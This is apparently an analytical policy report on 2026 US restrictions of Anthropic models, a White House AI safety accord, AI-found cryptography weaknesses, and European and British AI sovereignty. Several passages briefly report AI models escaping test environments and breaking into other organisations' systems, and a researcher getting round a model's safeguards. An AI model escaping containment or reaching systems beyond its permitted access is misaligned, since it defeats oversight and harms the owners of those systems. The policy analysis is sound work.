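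A court might have decided whether the order was legal, because Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued to overturn it. Members of Congress also asked about its legal basis in a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026). Anthropic chose to negotiate. It had sued over the Pentagon's designation, but that case took more than five months to reach a ruling on most of the claims, and a similar delay would have kept its two best models off the market. A company in that position has a strong reason to settle even if it thinks it would win. Officials can therefore use a legally doubtful power several times before a judge rules on it.

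### A warning from Amazon

Reddie traces the order to a researcher at Amazon who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the researcher's warning to officials. Amazon competes with Anthropic in AI models but has invested heavily in both Anthropic and its rival OpenAI, so its motives were mixed. The warning could have been both true and commercially useful to Amazon, but the government acted on it without publishing any test of whether it was true.

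Other accounts of the order differ. Anthropic called the episode a narrow misunderstanding and said that other models on sale could do the same things. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) adds that at least one security researcher who had seen the work considered it defensive research rather than a way round the safeguards. One report, based on a single source, suggested that officials also feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said nobody had raised this concern with it.

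Hoefer describes two possible tests for restricting a model. Under the first, officials would restrict a model only if it lets an adversary do something that other available models do not. This avoids hurting American firms for no benefit. Anthropic's defence relied on this test, and a group of cybersecurity experts who wrote to the government apparently agreed. Under the second, officials would restrict any model with a dangerous ability, even if other models on the market have it too. This makes sense if waiting for proof of a new danger would mean acting too late.

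The second test is also much easier to apply, because officials need to examine only one model instead of comparing it with every rival. Hoefer thinks this will push agencies towards broader controls, whether or not these are wise. Nearly every frontier model has some ability that an official could call sensitive, so officials could use this test to justify an order against almost any lab. The government had testers but no standard for which test results lead to which restrictions. Publishing one could reduce that risk.

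### Exemptions, and a different approach to OpenAI

On 26 June Lutnick wrote again, this time allowing a list of trusted American organisations to use Mythos 5. The foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic could use it too. He noted that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 stayed restricted even though it had the stronger safeguards, probably because the public could buy it, whereas officials could check everyone on a short list for Mythos 5.

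The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began to restore access. But Homeland Security News Wire points out that the decision covered only those two models. Officials could send a similar letter to any lab about its next model.

The government treated OpenAI more gently. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI showed officials what the model could do. At their request, it gave the model first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with them. OpenAI announced the limited release on 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, and called it a short-term step towards wider release. GPT-5.6 Sol came out in July. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI staged the release of Astra in September too, at first letting only trusted testers use its strongest hacking abilities.

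A staged release does less damage than a sudden shutdown because no businesses depend on the model yet. It also gives defenders a head start, as Glasswing did. Timing may fully explain the difference in treatment, since Fable 5 was already on sale when the warning arrived. But Anthropic was also suing the government at the time, and Trump and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had attacked it publicly. Nobody outside the government can tell how much the lawsuit mattered, because officials published neither the evidence nor the standard they applied. A company that suspects favouritism may decide that its best protection is to stay on good terms with the president.

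### The White House Accord

By late September, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed that their models had got out of test environments and reached other organisations' systems. On 29 September, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. The White House and the companies added deadlines for these on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

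| Layer | What the company agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models for dangerous abilities and for unintended access to other systems | Announce a process by 31 December 2026, with minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Assess the controls independently | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
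| Board committee | Receive the reports and oversee repairs | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

Unlike the June letters, the accord treats the six companies alike. It also sets dates that outsiders can check, unlike most of the promises AI companies made to the Biden White House in 2023. But each company hires its own auditor. Microsoft did the same for its Pentagon cloud, and that audit did not stop it from using engineers in China. The six will also meet regularly to write the standards, which may later become law. Rules written by the largest companies could favor them over smaller rivals and so increase concentration.

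Companies face no penalty for breaking the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI firms should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks credited the companies with accepting responsibility for safety. The accord may still have some force, because missing a published deadline would give Congress a reason to legislate and the White House an excuse to use harsher measures.

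Officials already seem to use such tools privately. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and sometimes slows them down, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime", but does not name the models or the legal power that officials used. If he is right, the June promise that early access would not become a licence now means little in practice, because a lab that remembers what happened to Fable 5 will take the NSA's objections seriously even without a formal order.

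### Weaknesses in cryptography

Secret cooperation was most justified in the last case of the year. Encryption relies on mathematical problems that are extremely hard to solve without a key. A program's maker can often fix a flaw in it within days, but a weakness in the mathematics affects every program that uses the encryption method. People then must replace the method, which can take years.

In July Anthropic published two improved attacks on cryptographic algorithms. One weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and the other affected a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Publication was fairly safe because neither result threatened systems in use.

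Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google privately told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. VandeHei dates these talks to the summer and says the secret held for months. On 2 December the NSA and two other agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use", but said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA separately called the discoveries, together with advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat", according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. The NSA urged the operators of the most sensitive government networks to change their encryption at once.

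The two messages confused even security experts. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that Bitcoin plunged and shares in cybersecurity companies soared. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI tried to calm people with a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). Each had found weaknesses while testing unreleased models, told the government promptly and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. The weaknesses did not affect the newer American standards for resisting quantum computers.

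Telling the government first probably protected a lot of people. If the companies had published their methods in the summer, criminals and foreign spies could have started developing attacks while almost every bank and ministry was still exposed. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to need several more years to change their own encryption, and now plan to finish in the first half of 2027. But keeping the methods secret cannot protect messages that spies have already copied and stored, hoping to read them later.

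The NSA also asked Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend their cryptography research, according to a New York Times report cited in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). Head Topics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*, citing the Financial Times, describes a narrower request for small teams that would coordinate closely with the agency. Officials feared that China would steal the results, a reasonable worry when labs may not be able to stop a determined state. The companies replied that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from finding the same weaknesses, and they appear to be continuing the work.

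The companies have the better argument against a full pause. Chinese labs are probably only months behind, but replacing encryption across the internet will take much longer, so a pause would end long before that work was finished. The NSA's narrower request is easier to defend because defenders could keep learning while fewer people handled the methods.

Still, early knowledge of weaknesses gives its holders power. The NSA protects American communications and also reads foreign ones, and reporters revealed in 2013 that it had worked to weaken encryption standards. Until other countries change their systems, the NSA may know of weaknesses in them that those countries cannot identify. No public evidence shows that it is exploiting such weaknesses. The agency is urging everyone to upgrade, which gives up much of the advantage it would gain by keeping quiet. This is good evidence that it puts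 defence first in this case.

Companies briefed by officials or labs also benefit, because they can replace the vulnerable methods first, while others must upgrade without knowing where the danger is greatest. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that his firm had been briefed on "a big deal" but could not share all the details, according to La Nación's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*. Markets moved after the warnings, so this knowledge was clearly also worth money, though there is no public evidence that anyone traded on it.

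Outsiders have had few ways to check any of this. Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. Independent cryptographers need to see the methods before they can test the official assurance that there is no immediate threat, and the companies have not said when they will publish them.

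## 2026: countries that rely on foreign AI companies

In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Al Carns, a British MP, said hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had suddenly lost access to Fable 5. Some businesses had built the models into their work and had to stop in the middle of tasks. Customers who had bought access through a cloud platform also lost it, because the order applied to Anthropic itself. Woodward and Rogoyski note that contracts usually offered these customers no remedy.

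The practical damage was probably modest. Anthropic's other models stayed available, as Chow reported in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (2026), and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. But governments abroad learned that a dispute between the US government and one company could interrupt services in their own countries. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, said that others can unplug any infrastructure they control. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, protested that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk", according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026).

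Austria urged the EU to look into hosting Anthropic (Abdullahi, 2026, *Austria Urges EU to Explore Hosting Anthropic After US AI Access Restrictions*). European data centres alone would not have helped in June, because an American company must obey US access restrictions wherever its servers are. Anthropic would have had to leave American jurisdiction, and the US government could have tried to stop it from taking its model weights.

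Théodore Christakis, a law professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes, argues in *The Anthropic episode* that the order was not a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. He is probably right, since the order covered all foreigners and ended up cutting off Americans too. But a hospital that relies on the model loses access whatever the motive, and allies who were not the target had no part in the talks that restored access.

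### Data, sanctions and conditions

A foreign government may also be able to obtain the data that users send to a model. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, requires American technology companies to give customers' data to US authorities in certain circumstances. According to Digital Magazin's *Cloud*, a legal opinion for Germany's interior ministry concluded that this includes data in European data centres. Language models make the problem worse because people tell them what they are doing and why. An official who asks for help with a negotiation may type in the government's whole position.

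The British government has examined only part of this risk. The AI minister, Narayan (2026), wrote in an April letter to the MP Chi Onwurah that Britain had assessed the CLOUD Act before approving certain transfers of personal data to the United States. According to Computer Weekly, another minister had said a month earlier that the technology department had made no central assessment of what the Act meant for the government's own data.

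Foreign policy in a company's home country can also affect whom it serves. In 2025 the United States sanctioned the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, who reportedly lost access to his Microsoft email. In a Commons debate (Hansard, 2026), the MP Martin Wrigley cited this as a case of systems "pulled out from under our feet". Microsoft has said it never stopped serving the court, so the case is narrower than Wrigley suggested. Still, an American company had to consider US sanctions when serving a court that the United States has never joined.

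Finally, a government that controls access can ask for something in return. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI since early 2024, and it has its own open-weight models, called Falcon. In exchange for an agreement with Washington on a five-gigawatt data-centre campus, it accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China.

The Emirates still depend on American chips. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to send them advanced chips unless the deal involves only preapproved organisations, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The same rule requires licences for Malaysia and Singapore but exempts qualifying buyers with American headquarters, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. A qualifying American company can therefore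 fill a data centre in Malaysia with chips that a Malaysian company would need a US licence to buy. Keeping such chips from Chinese firms is a reasonable aim, but the rule makes the host countries more dependent on American operators.

### What a country can build for itself

Woodward and Rogoyski, two researchers at the University of Surrey, argue that almost no country can become independent by training its own frontier models. The cost of the final training run for a leading model has multiplied by about 3.5 each year since 2020. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power, while Isambard-AI, Britain's best-known public AI supercomputer, draws about 5 megawatts. A country would also need experienced researchers, whom the leading labs pay very well.

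Training a model to a given level of performance becomes much cheaper over time, because better methods halve the computing needed roughly every eight months. After two years, a lab needs about an eighth as much. A determined country can therefore match an older model at a reasonable price. The result is good enough for sorting security alerts or checking code, but less suited to defending a network against an attacker with this year's model.

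Woodward and Rogoyski think that states without a frontier lab can afford more limited kinds of control, often called sovereignty. They give the costs only as orders of magnitude.

| What the country controls | What this involves | Rough cost | Risk it reduces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running models | Domestic computers that run open-weight or licensed models for government and vital infrastructure | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | A foreign cut-off |
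| Data and governance | National control of sensitive data and a legal right to audit AI systems | Modest, mostly for lawyers and institutions | Foreign access to data |
| National models | Adapting open-weight models to local languages and needs | Under $10 million per model | Neglect by global companies |
| Testing and skills | Independent tests and people who can run the systems | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Inability to judge or use a model |

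Their other figures allow a rough check on the cost of running models. Moonshot recommends at least 64 linked chips for Kimi K3. At the 100,000-chip cluster's price of $30,000 to $50,000 per chip, a set of 64 would cost about $2 million to $3 million. For $100 million, a country could buy 30 to 50 sets, before paying for electricity and staff. That might keep its cyber agency, main hospitals and key ministries working during a cut-off, but probably not its whole economy.

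Woodward and Rogoyski recommend combining these domestic capabilities with guarantees of access to foreign frontier models, stored copies of open-weight models, and computing power shared with other countries. They also warn against neglecting ordinary security. For a poor country, spending money on updating software and protecting passwords almost certainly buys more safety today than spending it on training a model.

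One objection to their argument is that export controls on software eventually fail, as American limits on encryption did. They accept this but reply that a country shut out for months or years would suffer in the meantime. A second objection is that AI's hacking abilities may level off, so that older models would be enough. The evidence has since moved further in their favour, as two OpenAI models solved AISI's hardest cyber test in December.

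The June order might also have been a one-off, though Woodward and Rogoyski argue that governments tend to reuse a tool once they have shown that it works. The staged release of GPT-5.6 later that month gives their argument some support. Most foreign customers kept the access they already had but had to wait for the new model.

### The trouble with open weights

A stored copy of an open-weight model is the only fallback that no government can switch off. But the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so a European ministry that wants protection from the US government may have to rely on a Chinese company. Running the model on the ministry's own computers would keep its data in-house, but the model could still have hidden behaviours, so the ministry would need to test it and limit which systems it can access.

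The supply of Chinese models is also uncertain. China's proposed export controls could delay or stop the release of its largest future models, and in July 2026 the United States was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. The Little Tech Association, writing for 179 founders and companies, asked officials to distinguish between a service that a foreign adversary controls and a model with public weights that an American firm runs itself. Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others signed a separate statement arguing that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. OpenAI and Anthropic, which mainly sell closed models, argued the opposite, and each group's position suited its business.

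An American restriction could also affect users of open models in other countries, because many run them through American cloud companies. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to keep copies of the models' weights on their own machines and practise switching to them. They also suggest using at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different countries.

A government could instead choose a less capable model from a country it trusts more. France's Mistral is the best-known European developer, and a group of British firms planned to release an open-weight model in late 2026. Hess (2026) reports in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that American open-weight models are exempt from Washington's new review of frontier models, which should make them easier to release. The loss of quality may hardly matter for drafting letters or summarising documents,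 but a cyber agency looking for flaws might reasonably prefer the stronger Chinese model on an isolated network.

### Britain tries to become indispensable

In March 2026 an MP asked the British government about the risk of frontier AI being concentrated in a few foreign countries. The defence minister Luke Pollard replied that such concentration made it harder to balance the capabilities Britain wants with "the assurance and freedom of action we need" (Parallel Parliament's *National Security*, 2026). The next month Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said Britain would specialise in a few technologies so important that other countries could never exclude it, and would not "go it alone" (DSIT's *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI*).

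Britain signed legally non-binding memoranda of understanding with two American companies, Anthropic in February 2025 and OpenAI that July. AISI's tests also give both companies a reason to keep cooperating. Neither the memoranda nor the tests kept Fable 5 available to British users in June. A 2025 policy brief from Cambridge University's Bennett School had already described Britain's partnerships with large technology companies as agreements for access that do little to build domestic capacity.

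The Ministry of Defence also relies on Palantir for core parts of its data systems. In September 2025 the two announced a five-year partnership. The ministry would look for up to £750 million of work for Palantir over that period, and the company planned to invest up to £1.5 billion in Britain. The investment may bring jobs and skills, but Britain could face the same switching costs as the Pentagon. It would also have less influence than the Pentagon over any order Washington gave the company.

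The British public sector also relies on foreign technology companies other than Palantir. *Public sector worryingly dependent on US tech*, by the think tank IPPR, examined £19.2 billion of spending with the sector's 150 largest technology suppliers. Companies with British headquarters received 42 per cent, but only 15 per cent went to companies that were fully British. IPPR's strict definition of "fully British" excluded companies that resell foreign products and those with mostly foreign staff.

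The June order strengthened critics of Kendall's approach. In July, Parliament's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published *Science diplomacy* (2026), which used the Anthropic case to question whether leverage was enough. Onwurah, the committee's chair, warned that Britain could lose access "at the whim of its partners" (Computer Weekly, *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition*). Two weeks later a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the technology department and divided its work among three others (informationmatters, *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #6*, 2026).

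Britain has put £500 million into a fund for domestic AI companies and plans another £140 million, as well as a £750 million supercomputer for 2030. Defence, telecoms and software firms want at least £20 billion invested over five years, according to ITPro's *UK tech execs call for £20 billion investment in sovereign AI*. Many of them would benefit from that spending. Even £20 billion would probably not pay for a single one-gigawatt data centre, which costs close to $40 billion. The government's science advisers want Britain to keep its access to foreign frontier models while exploring a publicly governed model of its own, according to Cyprus Mail's *UK urged to build domestic tech capabilities or lose AI sovereignty* (2026).

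### Europe's four levels of independence

The EU began its main response nine days before the shutdown. The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) warns that three foreign companies control over 70 per cent of Europe's cloud market and that a decision abroad could disrupt their services. European providers' share fell from 29 per cent in 2017 to 15 per cent in 2022. The Commission wants to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years and make public bodies assess how much independence each service needs.

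Digital Magazin and Mondaq's *European Commission’s Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* describe four levels.

| Level | Main requirement | Expected share of government data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Data stay in European data centres | 70% |
| 2 | No foreign state can shut the service down remotely | 20% |
| 3 | EU ownership and control, with citizenship rules for staff | 9% |
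| 4 | Full control of the software supply chain, free of foreign interference | About 1% |

Most government data would therefore get only level 1, which does not stop an American supplier from handing over data or obeying an order to suspend service. This level is acceptable for a library catalogue but not for a hospital's emergency systems, so much depends on how honestly officials classify each service. The levels apply to cloud services, so a ministry could rent a fully European cloud and still send its questions to an American model.

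The two members of the European Parliament leading work on the bill want to extend the assessments to critical activities in private companies, according to techUK's *European Parliament CADA Draft Report Launched by Rapporteurs*. Parliament has not settled its position, and the EU does not expect to adopt the law until late 2027. The Commission has not confirmed who will pay for the wider package, which includes chips and aims for €422 billion of investment over a decade.

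In September, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said that Europe need not develop frontier technology to gain the most value from it. But on 30 November she warned that relying on foreign AI would leave Europe's progress "at the mercy of others" and said Europe must speed up its work on frontier models, according to Yeni Şafak's *Von der Leyen urges Europe to accelerate AI adoption and tech sovereignty*. Europe could earn money by applying foreign models and still need its own for security, but the Commission has not yet explained how good those models must be.

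The EU has power over foreign labs that want European customers. In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about models that had broken into other organisations' systems. It may open formal investigations, which can lead to fines of up to 3 per cent of annual sales, according to a Bloomberg story relayed in Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*. Such pressure can make a lab more careful but cannot force it to offer its best model in Europe. The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model in September, three months after its release (Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026)).

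### Do duplicate systems make allies safer?

Satellite navigation is the closest precedent. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000 and kept the ability to deny access to it in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite having been a US ally for decades. Russia revived its system and China built another, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. The duplication helped when Galileo failed for several days in July 2019, because phones could still use GPS.

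A useful backup is harder to maintain for AI than for satellite navigation. A navigation satellite works for years, but a frontier model falls behind within months, so a country has to keep paying for replacements. National AI systems also tend to share components with the foreign services they are meant to back up. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a CNAS index in which about 70 per cent of national AI projects had a foreign partner, usually an American one. If a country's backup runs on American chips in a data centre operated by an American company, a single US government order could affect both the backup and the service it was meant to replace.

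A second AI system makes an ally safer if it can keep running when the main one stops and if staff have practised switching to it. Building a separate chatbot for each of the 27 EU countries would mostly add expense. Sharing the cost makes more sense, and the German MEP Sergey Lagodinsky has proposed pooling computing power with countries such as Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. The partners would still have to agree in advance who gets priority in a crisis, or they would become as dependent on one another as they had been on Washington.

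### What a guarantee of access would need

A company cannot guarantee foreign countries access to its AI by itself, because its government can forbid it to provide that access. An administration's promise may not last either. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that gave 18 close allies preferential access to American AI technology, and the Trump administration rescinded it four months later. A treaty or statute would be harder to abandon.

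Woodward and Rogoyski want published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, exemptions for allies, and remedies if access fails. Judging by the events of 2026, a useful agreement would have to settle several practical points:

- **Notice.** Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply in June, while the Pentagon took about six months to move most of its work off Claude. Even a month's notice would help only those with a fallback ready.
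- **Protected users.** Hospitals, power companies and national cyber agencies in allied countries could keep access during a wider suspension. Washington made a similar list in June, but only for American organisations.
- **An installed copy.** An ally could hold its own copy, as the Pentagon did with Claude. This is the strongest protection against a cut-off, but it makes theft of the weights more likely.
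- **Remedies.** The supplier or its government could owe compensation, or help customers move to another model.

The promise is also more credible if breaking it would hurt whoever made it. American labs earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, but that did not prevent the June order. IPPR's researchers think Britain's strengths, such as chip design, give it little bargaining power on its own, and they recommend an alliance of middle powers. The Netherlands, for instance, is home to ASML, the leading maker of the machines that print advanced chips. Withholding those machines would also hurt the allies, who need the chips, so the threat would be believable only in a serious dispute.

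The United States would almost certainly insist on an exception for emergencies, and it could make the guarantee meaningless if it alone decided what counted as an emergency. The agreement could require it to show the ally its evidence before using the exception. Britain's AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, have tested models together since 2024, so both countries already have people who could check a claim of emergency within days.

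## December 2026: how AI compares with earlier dual-use technologies in speed and spread

Britain and the United States can test an AI model together because they trust each other. Rivals that want to limit a dangerous technology must check each other's compliance, which is much harder for some technologies than for others. States have signed treaties limiting nuclear missiles and warships, but none limiting cyber weapons or modern drones. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines 24 technologies that states have used as weapons and traces much of the difference to two features.

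*Distinguishability* is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. If the two are hard to tell apart, each side needs inspectors inside the other's buildings to verify an agreement. *Integration* is how widely armed forces and civilians use the technology. If they use it almost everywhere, inspectors may learn secrets unrelated to the agreement. A technology that is both hard to distinguish and highly integrated falls into what Vaynman and Volpe call a "dead zone", where negotiations nearly always fail.

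Civilian and military nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, because the same plant can enrich uranium for power stations or bombs. But nuclear technology has few uses, and states keep it separate from the rest of their industry. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear know-how, but they raised no concerns about security beyond the nuclear programme. States could therefore accept intrusive inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.

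Biotechnology was a narrow field until the 1950s and has since spread through medicine and industry. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Partly for this reason, and partly because governments disagreed about commercial secrets and export controls, the Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing inspection system.

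| Technology | Telling military from civilian use | Breadth of use |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | Hard | Narrow |
| Biotechnology since the 1950s | Hard | Wide |
| Cryptography | Hard | Wide |
| AI models | Very hard | Wide and growing |
| Computing clusters | Hard, though the clusters are easy to find | Wide |

Vaynman and Volpe left cryptography out of their study because it is not itself a weapon, so its place in the table is a judgement based on their definitions. Banks and armies can use the same cipher, and an encrypted message doesn't reveal which of them sent it.

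"Dual Use Deception" predicts that AI will fall into a "dead zone" for arms control, where military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and inspections close enough to do so would expose secrets. AI models fit that description well. A copy of a model's weights looks the same whether its owner uses it to draft letters or to select targets, and the owner can switch between them by typing new instructions. To tell which use it was, an inspector would have to see the instructions and data, which are often the most secret part.

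Computing clusters are easier to monitor because they fill buildings, need cooling and draw a great deal of power, so satellites can often find them. But as Daley notes, the same cluster may run commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes, and these uses are not visible from above. Two states could plausibly agree to limit the size of clusters or to declare large training runs, but a promise not to use clusters for war would be much harder to verify.

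Military and civilian uses of a technology can become easier or harder to tell apart over time. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, where the United States could easily identify them, and it stopped demanding inspections. Military and civilian satellites, however, became harder to tell apart as satellites grew more versatile and more widely used. Armed forces could make military AI somewhat easier to distinguish by keeping their models on separate clusters, but commercial clusters could still do military work.

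The framework is about treaties, but integration also makes a technology harder to control at home. Hardly any civilians relied on the bomb plants when the Atomic Energy Commission took them over in 1947, but hospitals and banks lost a service within hours when the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 in 2026.

### How fast AI improves, gets cheaper and spreads

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, pays skilled people to complete tasks and times them. It uses these times to estimate a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached up to 27 hours. In March 2025 the figure was about 50 minutes.

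The cost of using AI is also falling quickly. In *The plunging price of thought*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games such as chess. Since 2023 that cost has fallen by about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) calculate that this is four times as fast as the fall in the cost of DNA sequencing.

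The comparison with other technologies is less well established than the fall in AI prices. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* points out that the data for each technology cover different periods, and that Epoch AI measured AI costs directly only from 2023. The fall has also slowed, from 66 per cent a quarter to 32 per cent over two years, according to *Yapay zekada benzeri görülmemiş ucuzlama rallisi*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ. Even at the slower rate, a given ability becomes nearly five times cheaper each year.

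Falling costs increase the risk of misuse by putting expensive abilities within reach of people with little money. GPT-6.2 Astra's run through AISI's hardest cyber test cost $168. If the cost of hacking fell 13-fold in a year, the same run would then cost about $13, although hacking may not get cheaper at the same rate as answering exam questions.

Open-weight models show how fast AI abilities spread beyond their original developers. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in December 2026 that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best public closed models. In October, Epoch AI had estimated the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb 49 months after the United States did, a gap about sixteen times as long as the overall gap in AI and seven times as long as the one in cybersecurity.

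This comparison understates how widely AI spreads. In 1949 the Soviet Union became the second government to have the bomb, after building reactors and processing plants at enormous expense and with the help of spies. Small companies and criminals can use an open-weight model as soon as a lab publishes it.

In other ways, the comparison makes AI's spread look more dramatic than it is. A nuclear test proves that a weapon works, but a benchmark score doesn't prove that a model will perform well outside the benchmark. The Soviet Union also gained a lasting ability, since a bomb of 1949 design would be just as destructive today. A three-month-old model may already be losing value against an opponent with a newer one. Someone with a few dozen chips can run a strong open-weight model but cannot run 100,000 copies of it, as a large lab may be able to.

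The Soviet Union would have built a bomb whatever Washington published, but the spread of AI also depends on whether labs choose to release their models openly. If Chinese labs stopped publishing their best weights, which China's proposed export controls could cause, the gap between open and closed models would grow. A closed Chinese model might still be only a few months behind American ones, so the lead American labs hold is separate from how soon everyone else gets similar abilities.

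### What a delay costs

METR's doubling time of 3.6 months shows roughly how much AI changes while a government decides. Over a delay of *m* months, task length grows by a factor of 2<sup>m/3.6</sup>. During an 18-month approval, as the Pentagon once required for classified networks, task length doubles five times, a 32-fold increase.

The table also shows the result for a seven-month doubling time (METR's original estimate for the years since 2019) and for a 13-fold yearly fall in cost (Epoch AI's figure).

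| Delay | Growth in task length, doubling every 3.6 months | Growth, doubling every 7 months | Fall in the cost of a given score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-month approval | 32-fold | 6-fold | 47-fold |
| Six-month removal of a supplier | 3.2-fold | 1.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Three-month approval | 1.8-fold | 1.3-fold | 1.9-fold |

Suppose a company's best model can do one-hour tasks when the Pentagon starts to vet it. If the company keeps up with the faster trend, it will have a model that can do 32-hour tasks, or four days' work, by the time the Pentagon approves the first one. The recent rise from 50 minutes to 27 hours was also about 32-fold and took 20 months, although METR added longer and harder tasks in between.

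The doubling time seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on LessWrong, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks and found that doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent. But small errors compound over a long delay. If the 3.6-month estimate is off by up to 10 per cent either way, growth over 18 months could be anywhere from 23-fold to 47-fold, while growth over three months would be between 1.7-fold and 1.9-fold. A government that approves suppliers quickly therefore has less need to predict the technology correctly.

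The doubling time could also change. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI progress there was, very roughly, twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI models were helping. Anthropic withheld the most important evidence from the public, saying it could help competitors. If the finding is right, delays will do more harm than the table suggests, but outsiders can do little to check it.

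The table does not show how outdated the Pentagon's own models will be. An approved company can supply newer models once each passes its own tests, so a slow approval mainly leaves the Pentagon with fewer suppliers in the meantime. An installed copy does fall behind, so if a copy of Claude matched the best models at the start of the six-month removal period, by the end it could do tasks only about a third as long as the best models could.

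### Why task length is not military value

A model that can do tasks 32 times as long is not 32 times as useful to an army. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks used to measure this come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, and a computer can usually score the answers. Military staff more often work with incomplete information and may not learn for months whether they were right.

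Two of the differences Witkin lists in *Against the METR graph* are especially important in war. METR's original tasks involved no other agents, so nobody was trying to deceive or stop the model, and few of the tasks punished mistakes. In war, an enemy will hide launchers and plant false signals, and a single error can kill civilians.

A 50 per cent success rate is also far too low for many military uses. METR publishes time horizons for 80 per cent success, but says that measuring 99 per cent would require many more tasks. Failures are concentrated in particular tasks. On tasks of about the length that GPT-5 completed half the time, it always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. An armed force can learn more by repeatedly testing a model on the tasks it would be used for than by looking at the model's time horizon.

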